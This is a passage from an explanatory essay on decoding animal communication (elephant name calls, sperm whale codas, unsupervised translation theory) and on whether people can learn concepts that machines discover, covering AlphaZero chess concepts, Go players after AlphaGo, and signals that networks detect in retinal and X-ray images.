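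To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the world and the human source independently. To remove the human source, they could let one robot roam a forest with only sonar and another with only a camera, then train a separate network on each robot's recordings, without labels, captions or anyone choosing what to record. Both robots would then record the same few thousand places, and a program would try to match the two networks' vectors for those places without information about which ones belonged together. To remove the shared world instead, researchers could have the same group of people write about two simulated worlds with different objects and physics, then train a separate language model on each set of texts.

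If the world produces the agreement, the robots' networks should match and the language models should not, except on features that both simulations share. If the human source produces it, the reverse should happen. Testing untrained networks would show how much similarity comes from the design alone, and the researchers would have to choose their similarity measure in advance. People would still influence the forest experiment by choosing the sensors and building the networks.

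*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has begun to extend the question to networks that learn to predict how their surroundings will change after an action. Such networks would also allow a test of Rescher's view. Researchers could give two robots identical sensors but have one hunt moving targets and the other only avoid obstacles. If their networks no longer matched, the difference would have to come from the robots' tasks.

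## How far has the translation of animal signals got?

Animals are a better test of translation than a pair of language models trained on much the same text, because whatever concepts a sperm whale has, it didn't get them from human writing or photographs. Animals also signal to each other, so there may be something to translate. But there is no bilingual speaker to check a translation, so researchers need another way to test it.

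### From patterns to meanings

Someone who knew no English could learn from a large body of text that "u" nearly always follows "q" and that "good" often comes before "morning", without learning what a morning is. Similarly, regularities in an animal's calls suggest that there is a system, but they don't show what the calls are about, or whether they are about anything, since piano music also has plenty of structure and usually doesn't refer to anything.

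To work out what a signal means, researchers have to link it to something outside the signal. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz, 2025) describes a proposal to treat a call's meaning as the circumstances that accompany it more often than chance would predict. Suppose a hawk is overhead for 30 of the 40 times a bird gives a certain call, but only 5% of the rest of the time. The call probably has something to do with hawks, but the bird might simply be frightened, and other birds nearby might ignore the call.

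To test what listeners learn from the call, researchers play a recording of it when the hawk is absent and watch what the birds do. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants* (2010), King, Soltis and colleagues played the buzz of disturbed honeybees to elephants, which retreated, shook their heads and rumbled. When the team played only the rumbles, elephants again shook their heads, and they moved away further and faster than they did after other rumbles. Head-shaking may keep bees from stinging, so the response suits the danger. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (2014), Soltis, King and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the voices of Samburu herders, who compete with elephants for water. Other elephants became watchful and fled when they heard recordings of the alarm calls that the voices had prompted.

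The bee rumble could still mean "bees", "run" or "something here stings", which is Quine's problem of radical translation again. The difference hardly matters to anyone who wants to keep elephants off a field. Salis and colleagues point out a more practical limitation, which is that some meanings produce no observable response. If a call tells resting animals to stay put, they will go on resting whether or not they understood it.

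### Elephants that answer to their names

Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, had a program guess from the sound of a rumble which elephant the caller was addressing. The program was right for 27.5% of 437 calls, compared with 8% when the researchers shuffled the acoustic measurements.

The program could have identified the listener just by recognising the caller, since each elephant in the recordings called to only some of the others. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared rumbles from the same caller. Rumbles to the same elephant were more alike than rumbles to different elephants, even when those elephants had the same kind of relationship to the caller, such as both being her offspring.

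They then played recordings to 17 wild elephants. Each heard one call originally addressed to it and one that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. The elephants approached and answered sooner when the call had been addressed to them, and they made about 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant called eight times and walked up to the loudspeaker after hearing the call addressed to it, but called only once after hearing the other. Because both recordings came from the same caller, a preference for one friend's voice can't explain the difference.

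The team doesn't have a list of names, and it can't yet compose a call to a particular elephant, only replay a recorded one. When it trained the program on some callers and tested it on others, the program did no better than chance (1.1% against 1.4%). Different elephants may use different names for the same friend, or a shared name may be hard to find in a rumble that also reflects the caller's age, sex and emotional state. By another measure, rumbles from different callers to the same elephant were slightly more alike than expected, so whether elephants share names for the same friend is still an open question. Pardo and colleagues also couldn't be sure that every recording they played contained a name.

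Another approach is to have the animals sort the signals themselves. The Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026) describes how Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, divided zebra finches' calls into 11 types and trained the birds to press a button to hear them. Only one type a day earned seeds, so the birds learned to wait after that call and cut the others short. They mixed up long-distance and short-distance contact calls, which sound very different but have related uses, yet never confused the short-distance contact call with a short alarm call that sounds much like it.

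The foundation concludes that a call gives the bird a mental image of its meaning. The mistakes are good evidence that finches group calls by use, but they don't establish that conclusion. A bird might group calls this way because they have led it to act in similar ways in the past, whether or not it forms an image.

### The whale alphabet

Sperm whales hunt by echolocation in the dark and socialise between dives. They exchange codas, short bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists used to sort codas into a fixed list of types by the number and timing of the clicks, with 21 types in the Caribbean. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from a clan off Dominica and found that four features account for much more of the variety:

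- Rhythm is the relative spacing of the clicks, however long the coda lasts. There are 18 rhythms.
- Tempo is the coda's overall duration, which clusters around five values.
- Rubato, a term from music, is a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end, which occurs in 4% of codas.

The whales seem to notice the two subtler features. When two whales' codas overlapped, their durations differed by 0.099 seconds on average. Sharma and colleagues would expect a difference of 0.129 seconds if the whales were matching only the type of coda. After an ornament, the other whale was more likely to join in, pause or stop.

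If rubato has three settings (longer, shorter or steady) and an ornament is either there or not, the number of possible codas is:

*18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540*

Choosing among 540 codas takes about 9.1 bits, roughly twice the 4.4 bits for 21 types. The whales don't use every combination, but they use at least 143 of them frequently, which would allow about 7.2 bits. A whale in an exchange produces a coda roughly every four seconds, so even at 9.1 bits per coda the rate is little more than two bits a second, compared with about 39 for human speech. These figures measure capacity and don't show that codas mean anything, just as a throw of a die yields 2.6 bits without conveying a message.

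All of these features concern the number and timing of clicks. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) looked instead at how the clicks sound. They got the idea from a neural network that had learned to imitate codas and picked up differences in frequency that researchers had mostly ignored. Human vocal folds produce pulses, and the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, which distinguish "ah" from "ee". Beguš and colleagues think an air sac in the whale's nose strengthens certain frequencies in its clicks in the same way.

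Beguš and colleagues found two patterns in 1,214 codas. An "a-coda" has one formant below 10 kilohertz, at about 5,800 hertz, and an "i-coda" has two, at about 3,800 and 6,600. The clicks within a coda nearly always follow the same pattern, which would be surprising if the differences were accidental. The vowel names are only an analogy. Changing a vowel turns "bat" into "bit", but no one has shown that changing a coda's vowel changes its meaning. They acknowledge that the patterns could be a by-product of something nobody yet understands.

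Human listeners may have missed these patterns because of their timing. According to National Geographic's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'*, Beguš began to look at codas differently after Pardo told the whale researchers that elephants sometimes wait several minutes before answering to their names. Whales' sense of a quick reply may differ from ours just as much. Speeding up the codas and cutting out the silences makes the vowels much easier to notice.

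Cowing (2026), in *CETI / SETI*, summarises more regularities that the same group found in April 2026. A-codas are generally longer than i-codas, and i-codas come in a short and a long form. A click at the edge of a coda sometimes takes on the sound of the neighbouring coda, much as people soften the "d" in "handbag" before the "b". Kemeny (2026), in *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, adds that one common rhythm was evenly split between the two vowels, while a-codas were more common in others. In Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Beguš cautioned, "We don't know for certain whether they carry meaning".

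Sinha and Chavan (2026) extended this description in *Rhythm of the Deep*. They analysed 1,952 codas and found that the sound of the clicks helps to predict the sound of the whole coda beyond what timing does, and that earlier codas help to predict later ones. But *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (October 2026) still lists as a goal working out what codas encode. Researchers do know that coda types mark a whale's clan and that some codas carry information about the caller, which is the kind of thing a person's accent reveals whatever they are talking about.

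Researchers have begun to link the whales' calls to behaviour. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, the organisation behind much of this research, told Kemeny that his team is starting to predict simple behaviour such as diving from the whales' voices. Such predictions don't show what the calls mean. Smithsonian magazine's *Sperm whales seem to change their calls when ships are near* describes a study in which whales used a- and i-codas differently amid ship noise. Perhaps one pattern warns of ships, or perhaps the whales were only trying to be heard, as people do in a loud bar.

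Playing the codas back in quiet water might settle it. Sharma and colleagues think such experiments are necessary but want to understand the structure first, partly because playback could have lasting effects on a very vulnerable population. Even watching the whales is difficult, because they spend about 50 minutes of every hour diving, to depths of more than 1.6 kilometres. Marine Technology News' *Project CETI Tracks Sperm Whale Conversations in Real Time*, which gives these figures, describes a robot glider that follows the whales by sound.

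### Could recordings be enough?

Some of Project CETI's researchers have asked whether whale recordings could be translated without any examples already translated into English. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) defines a correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. To approximate her translation, a computer would apply many candidate translators to the recordings and keep the one whose English is most plausible, as measured by a language model, which assigns probabilities to texts.

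A translator's errors tend to show up as it translates more text. Suppose it renders a whale's word for "reef" as "ocean basin". "I just returned from the ocean basin" sounds plausible by itself, but soon the whale reports seeing many sea turtles at the basin, where turtles don't live. The language model GPT-3 assigned the text with "ocean basin" throughout about a thousandth of the probability of the correct text. The translator could also change "turtles", but then it would have to keep changing other words to match.

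Here is how the elimination works in numbers. Suppose that a mistranslated text has a 10% chance of coming out as nonsense. A translator that gets 50 texts wrong has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of never producing any. Out of a million such translators, about 5,000 would survive. If each got 200 texts wrong, there would almost certainly be no survivors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error of the best-scoring translator is, up to a constant factor, at most:

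*log N / (α × min(m, T))*

*N* is the number of candidate translators, *α* is the share of texts that count as nonsense in both languages, *m* is the number of recorded texts and *T* is the number of different texts in the animal's language. The smaller of *m* and *T* sets the limit. A species with a dozen messages soon runs out of new ones to test, however long researchers keep recording. The theory therefore implies, surprisingly, that a richer language is easier to translate.

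Their other model is about relations between things. Take three Welsh sentences about which fish eat which, one of them "bwytaodd siarc siarc". If the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", then "siarc" is probably "shark". The word that appears alongside it elsewhere is then probably "salmon", and so on. The error in this case is at most roughly:

*log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)*

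Here *n* is the number of things the English describes, *r* is the number the animal's language describes, *d* is the average number of relations per thing, and *α* is now how far the two languages agree about those relations. More recordings shrink only the second part. If agreement falls by half, the first part quadruples, and each thing needs four times as many relations to make up for it.

Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed the results on artificial languages they generated at random. Whether the results apply to whales depends on the assumptions, some of which are much more believable than others.

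The idea that humans and whales would find some of the same statements nonsensical is quite reasonable. Whale calves nurse from their mothers, as human babies do, and a whale can't die three times tomorrow any more than a person can. The theory also requires less than structural alignment does, because whale communication need not follow the same overall pattern as English, as long as its translations are things somebody might sensibly say.

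The theory's weak point is its judge of what is sensible, which must never rule out a correct translation. The judge is a language model that learned what is plausible from people, who live on land and mostly rely on sight. A whale that finds squid in the dark by sound might often remark on things that no human has ever described. The right translation could then look like gibberish, and the model could rate it below a wrong one about something familiar. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest giving the model a description of whales' lives, which would help as far as people already understand those lives. In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge*, Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University expect the human umwelt to bias such judgements forever.

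The main version of the theory also assumes that different messages always have different translations. But if the mermaid found no English words for a remark about sonar, she might write only "(something about echolocation)". If she did that for 50 different remarks, they would all have the same translation, and the lost distinctions would be those that depend on the whale's body. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch how to extend the theory to translations that lose information, and they suggest that the mermaid might manage something better, as blind people do with words for seeing.

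The theory also starts from text, so someone must already have decided which parts of the signal matter. In 2022, codas were usually described by the timing of their clicks, and a transcript of that timing would have left out the vowels. The theory's simplest sign of success, millions of translations in fluent and consistent English, is far away. In *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate artificial codas using about 10,000 real ones from two decades of recording.

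Even millions of fluent translations might not be enough to show that a translator is accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, so someone would still have to check the translations against what the animals do.

### What would count as talking to an animal?

Yovel, who studies bats, and Rechavi, who studies worms, proposed a test for machine translation of animal signals. According to ScienceAlert, the machine must use the animal's own signals, not ones it learned from people, and must do so in several kinds of situation, not just courtship or danger. The animal must also respond measurably, as it would to one of its own kind.

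Researchers have met each of these criteria, but apparently never all three together. A robot bee can use the bees' own signal, the waggle dance, to send real bees to a particular spot, which is a natural response, but it can only communicate a location. The elephants also responded naturally to their own calls, but in essentially only one situation, being called. Elie's finches responded to 11 types of call from different parts of their lives, but they did so by waiting for seeds, which isn't how finches answer each other.

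The last criterion, fooling the listener, can't be essential to communication, because a tourist with a terrible accent can communicate in French even though no one takes him for a Frenchman. Nor is it sufficient. In Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*, Yovel says that his team has generated a bat call that no bat ever made. The call might mean "hello", "go away" or nothing, and if a bat moves an ear, that might show only that it heard a sound. The requirement of several situations matters so much because a sound may get one suitable response by chance but is unlikely to keep getting them.

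The businessman Jeremy Coller now funds a yearly prize of $100,000 for progress. The 2025 award went to a team led by Laela Sayigh, for evidence that some dolphin whistles, other than those that identify individuals, could function like words. Elie won in 2026. A grand prize, an investment of up to $10 million, is for a team that gets an animal to communicate with it independently, without the animal recognising that it is dealing with humans. In June 2026 Coller called two-way communication "tantalizingly out of reach", although he expects someone to achieve it by 2030. Zacarian of the Earth Species Project, which applies AI to animal signals, told Nautilus that she thinks of AI as an assistive tool, like a microscope, and doesn't expect a Rosetta Stone for every species.

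### Talking to cells

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wants to extend translation beyond animals to cells and tissues. He thinks that these pursue goals of their own, such as building an organ of the right shape, and that AI could help humans communicate with them. His laboratory has changed the voltage across cell membranes in frog embryos and made eyes grow in places such as the gut and tail. The researchers triggered this growth without specifying what each cell should do, which Levin sees as closer to persuading the cells than to assembling an eye. He imagines software that would take a person's drawing of an organ and find the signals that get cells to build it.

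This could be very useful in medicine, but influencing a system is not the same as conversing with it. Rechavi once asked Yovel whether giving a worm a scent signal and getting a reaction counted as talking to it. Yovel thought it was borderline, because the communication was limited to one specific context. The case for conversation is weaker with Levin's frog tissue, because there is less reason to think that anything in it understands a message. Someone pressing a light switch also sets off a complicated process without needing to understand it.

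Levin could reply that conversation comes in degrees, and that a tissue that can reach the same result by different routes does more than a switch does. That seems right, but in the frog experiments instructions mostly go one way, from people to cells. For something more like a conversation, the cells would have to send signals that people could interpret, for example about what they were going to build, and what the cells did next would have to depend on how people answered.

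## Can people learn what a machine has discovered?

Unlike the cells in Levin's experiments, a chess program can show people its move in any position, along with the moves it predicts will come next. Kuhn's physics students learned the word "force" mostly from examples, and people might learn a program's ideas the same way. Games are a good place to try this because the learner and the program use the same board and rules, and researchers can measure whether the learner's play improves.

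AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless correspond closely to its internal representations. A machine concept is a distinction that an artificial system draws and uses, whether or not people have words for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for machine concepts beyond those that match human ones, and tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players.

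### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. A neural network turns the position into vectors and suggests promising moves, and a search then follows those moves further ahead. The search produces one preferred line of play and many lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason for the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's vectors. To find that direction, they solve the following problem:

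*minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t*

Here *z⁺ₜ* is the network's vector for the position *t* moves into the preferred line, *z⁻ₜ* is the vector at the same point in a worse line, and *v* is the concept vector. The dot means multiplying each number in *v* by its counterpart in *z* and adding the results, giving the position a score. If the preferred line increases whatever the concept stands for, its positions have to score higher than those in the worse line. If the preferred line avoids it, the researchers reverse the inequality. Keeping the sum of the absolute values in *v* small makes most of its numbers zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the thousands of numbers in the network's vector.

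Suppose that the vectors have only three numbers and that the scores must differ by at least 2. Without a minimum gap, a vector of zeros would always be the simplest. The preferred line passes through (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 0), and the worse line through (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 2). The concept vector (0, 1, 0) gives the preferred positions scores of 5 and 6, and the others 3 and 4. The vector (0, 1, −1) also works, but ignoring the minus sign, its numbers add up to 2 instead of 1, so the method chooses (0, 1, 0).

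The researchers began their search for advanced ideas with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength, so it would score about 61% of the points in a match between the two.

Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represents. For each concept, they selected positions that fit it, called prototypes. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This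 stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

They then checked whether each concept was new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out a set of building-block vectors for each group of games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's vectors always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of vectors from the grandmasters' games. About 27% of the remaining concepts failed, so out of 1,000 candidates about 17 would survive both filters.

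The novelty filter compares games, which are an imperfect record of what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it. The number of puzzles the grandmasters solved before any teaching is therefore better evidence of whether the ideas were new to them.

### Testing four world champions

The participants were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

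In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, AlphaZero later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally count as nine points for six. This trade leaves White better off if Black's pawn has advanced, but losing if it hasn't.

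| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives this player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The published article gives it as 7 of 15 but still reports an improvement of six percentage points, when it should be nine.

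Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The preprint discusses one concept that a grandmaster did not learn. Schut and colleagues note that some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may be harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points.

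Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small. If eight scores rise, three stay the same, two fall and the total gain is 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but much less certain. A cruder check counts only whether each concept's score rose or fell. If both were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would rise about 5% of the time.

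The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a player might simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, although they think players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. If that group had improved just as much, the particular concepts would not have mattered.

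The scoring also leaves room for doubt. An answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so an equally good alternative counted as a mistake, and a player could gain points by getting better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. The players' comments suggest that they learned more than prediction. One explained that a quiet queen move in AlphaZero's solution kept an enemy knight out, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance on the other side. The player was connecting the move to things they already knew, which is part of understanding.

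The researchers could describe each concept only roughly. They summed up one as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they think a truly new concept may need a new word. The grandmasters' results are modest evidence that experts can start using such a concept before anyone has put it into words.

### Keeping a discovery after the machine has gone

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a much larger experiment with a control group. Their 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 points joined by links. Following a link won or lost a certain number of points, and each player made ten moves. Most people kept choosing the best immediate reward, which could earn them at most ten times 200, or 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 in order to reach links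 worth 400:

*3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650*

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were programs. The programs had practised on 1,000 networks and the humans on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player solve four networks. They knew that some players might be programs, but not which ones. No player saw the same network twice, so memorising a route didn't help.

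Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a program. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of players in mixed populations wrote that they took losses on purpose, although they knew nobody would pass their notes on. They could therefore describe what they had learned as well as use it.

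Some of the benefit faded. Players who learned directly from the programs' generation scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations, but three generations later the difference was about 229 points.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery has to meet three conditions to last among people:

- People rarely make the discovery by themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
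- They can see that it works better than what they already do.

In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but could not learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a computer simulation, strategies that were hard to discover survived when each player copied the best performer but not when players copied someone at random, which shows why it matters that people can recognise success.

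The researchers designed the final game to meet these conditions, so the experiment shows that a machine's discovery can last among people, but not how often this happens. Unlike AlphaZero's concepts, the strategy can also be put in a few words, "take the losses early". Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case where people use a machine's results without learning its skill.

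### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Professional Go has provided a test outside the laboratory. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there.

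AlphaGo learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing itself. Silver says that over 40 days it rediscovered joseki, the standard sequences people play in the corners of the board, and then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study and use those new sequences.

Professionals have also become better at the game. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made better decisions after such programs arrived, and the improvement was associated with moves that nobody had played before. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves and found that players made fewer and smaller errors and that their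 moves matched the program's more often, especially early in the game.

Players can't consult a program during an official game, so they must have learned something. Part of it could be memorised moves, since players can prepare openings at home, but the middle of a game rarely repeats. Even moves that are new to human play could be memorised, because the player may have first seen them on a screen.

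The timing suggests that players needed more than to see AlphaGo's moves in order to learn from them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves matched those of a similar program much more often from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that professionals began to play more like AI once they could follow a program's reasoning, such as its estimates of who was winning and the continuations it predicted. By comparison, Korean players in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, according to *Computers and chess masters*.

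Researchers disagree about how much AI has changed the way people play go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games played between humans since 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves. But it looked mainly at the first two moves of each game, and a player's style can change a great deal after that.

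Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied whole positions. They treated each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network, and linked two points strongly if adding a stone at a random spot tended to change who would probably control both. From these links they calculated what they call tension, which is high when a single move can affect many unsettled areas at once. Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and are closer to the level found in games a strong program plays against itself. Greater skill alone doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

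Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to AI, but it began around 2008, when professionals could still easily beat the best Go programs and so probably learned little from them. Something else, perhaps online play, may have started the trend before AI accelerated it. In evenly balanced positions, humans make more errors as unsettled fights accumulate, while the error rate in games between programs seems to stay low.

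### Signs in the eye and in X-rays

Go players have the same information about the board as the program does. Doctors can likewise see the medical images that a neural network analyzes, yet networks have found information in such images that doctors had overlooked for decades.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day but had not known that a patient's sex was visible in them.

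In a 2023 study, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tried to find the signs and teach them to people. They trained their own network and used software to highlight the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer. The highlighted pictures suggested 14 ways men's and women's eyes might differ. Nine of these held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine did so again in another.

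In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at telling the sexes apart but did much better afterwards.

This teaching worked because people already had words for vessels, branches and darkness, and only had to learn where to look. Its success doesn't show that the network used the same five signs, since highlighting shows which areas matter but not which of their features do. Researchers could test this by altering the vessels in a photograph and checking whether the network's answer changed.

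Nobody has managed the same with race and X-rays. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. The networks scored from 0.91 to 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers tested whether body mass, disease, breast density or bone density could explain the result, but none came close. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that human experts could not tell they were X-rays.

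William Lotter found in 2024 that the information comes partly from how hospitals take and process the images, which may differ between groups of patients. Nobody has yet found signs that a radiologist could learn. The useful patterns seem to be spread over the whole image, at both coarse and fine scales, so highlighting one area does not help. Teachers could still try labelled examples without any description, as Schut and colleagues did with chess. But if a filtered image looks plain grey to an expert, it may contain nothing a human eye can detect.

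This failure matters in practice because a network meant to detect disease might partly base its answer on race, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell.

### Patterns that people barely see

The X-ray result fits what Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019, when they trained a network on photographs with almost invisible changes and labels that looked wrong. They called a pattern "robust" if it still indicates the right category after tiny changes to the image, and "non-robust" if such changes can make it indicate a different one. A cat's ears are robust, but a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats may not be.

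In the strictest test, every training photograph had the label of the next category in a list of ten, so learning from anything a person could see in it would lead to the wrong answer. The network still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Later work has made this result look less general. Preetum Nakkiran soon showed that a change can fool a network without containing any useful pattern for a new network to learn. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the faint patterns were far less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. Some of the patterns may therefore reflect one way of training networks more than they reflect what cats look like.

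People are also slightly sensitive to these changes. In a 2023 Google DeepMind study, participants saw two slightly altered versions of a photograph and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if neither showed one. The researchers had altered one version so that a network would classify it as a cat. People chose that version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels out of 256. The effect was too small to train doctors to rely on. But it means "invisible" is sometimes too strong a word for what networks detect, and tests of human learning should measure people's choices as well as ask them what they see.

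### When explanations help and when they do harm

In 1988, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie defined three levels of machine learning. Learning is "weak" if a program's predictions improve with more data, and "strong" if the program also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. It is "ultra-strong" if the program also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying only the data.

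*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes work from 1990 in which a program produced comprehensible rules for predicting part of a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Such rules make the learning strong. To show that it is ultra-strong, someone would have to show that biologists who read the rules become better at the task than biologists who see only the sequences and structures. The AlphaZero study did not make this kind of comparison. Brinkmann and colleagues come closer, because their human-only populations played the same game without a machine to learn from, but their programs only demonstrated the strategy and never stated it.

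Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested the standard in 2018 with Metagol, a program that writes what it learns as short logical rules. They used a relational concept, which is one defined by how things are connected. "Grandparent", for example, means the parent of a parent. Participants could not work out the concept from examples, but they applied it correctly after reading the program's definition. For concepts like this, finding the rule is the hard part, and a machine can do it for people.

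In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that a machine's rules can also make people worse at a game. Their participants learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses, and some received rules that a program had learned. The rules helped in positions a player could win in two moves. In positions that took three, people who had received the rules did worse than people who had practised without them.

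The rules for the longer wins were correct, so the harm came from trying to use them. Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window". People must be able to learn the rule with the time and examples they get, and applying it mentally must take less effort than solving the problem without it. A computer can check every reply an opponent might make, but a person who tries this soon loses track, and might have done better by trusting a rougher idea of their own. A printout of one of AlphaZero's concept vectors would be far outside this window, because no grandmaster could use it to choose a move, even though it would list exactly which of the network's numbers matter and by how much.

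## Can a machine put its own concepts into human words?

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves, but AlphaZero could not explain them in words. A language model can write fluent English about almost anything, so people could ask it about its concepts. But English may have no words for those concepts, and a fluent answer may be largely unrelated to the model's internal computation.

### Two overlapping sets

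Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, draws the problem as two overlapping circles, one for everything humans represent and the other for everything machines represent. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) places AlphaGo's 37th move in the part that belongs to machines alone. AlphaGo may have chosen the move because it recognised a general pattern on the board that people still haven't identified.

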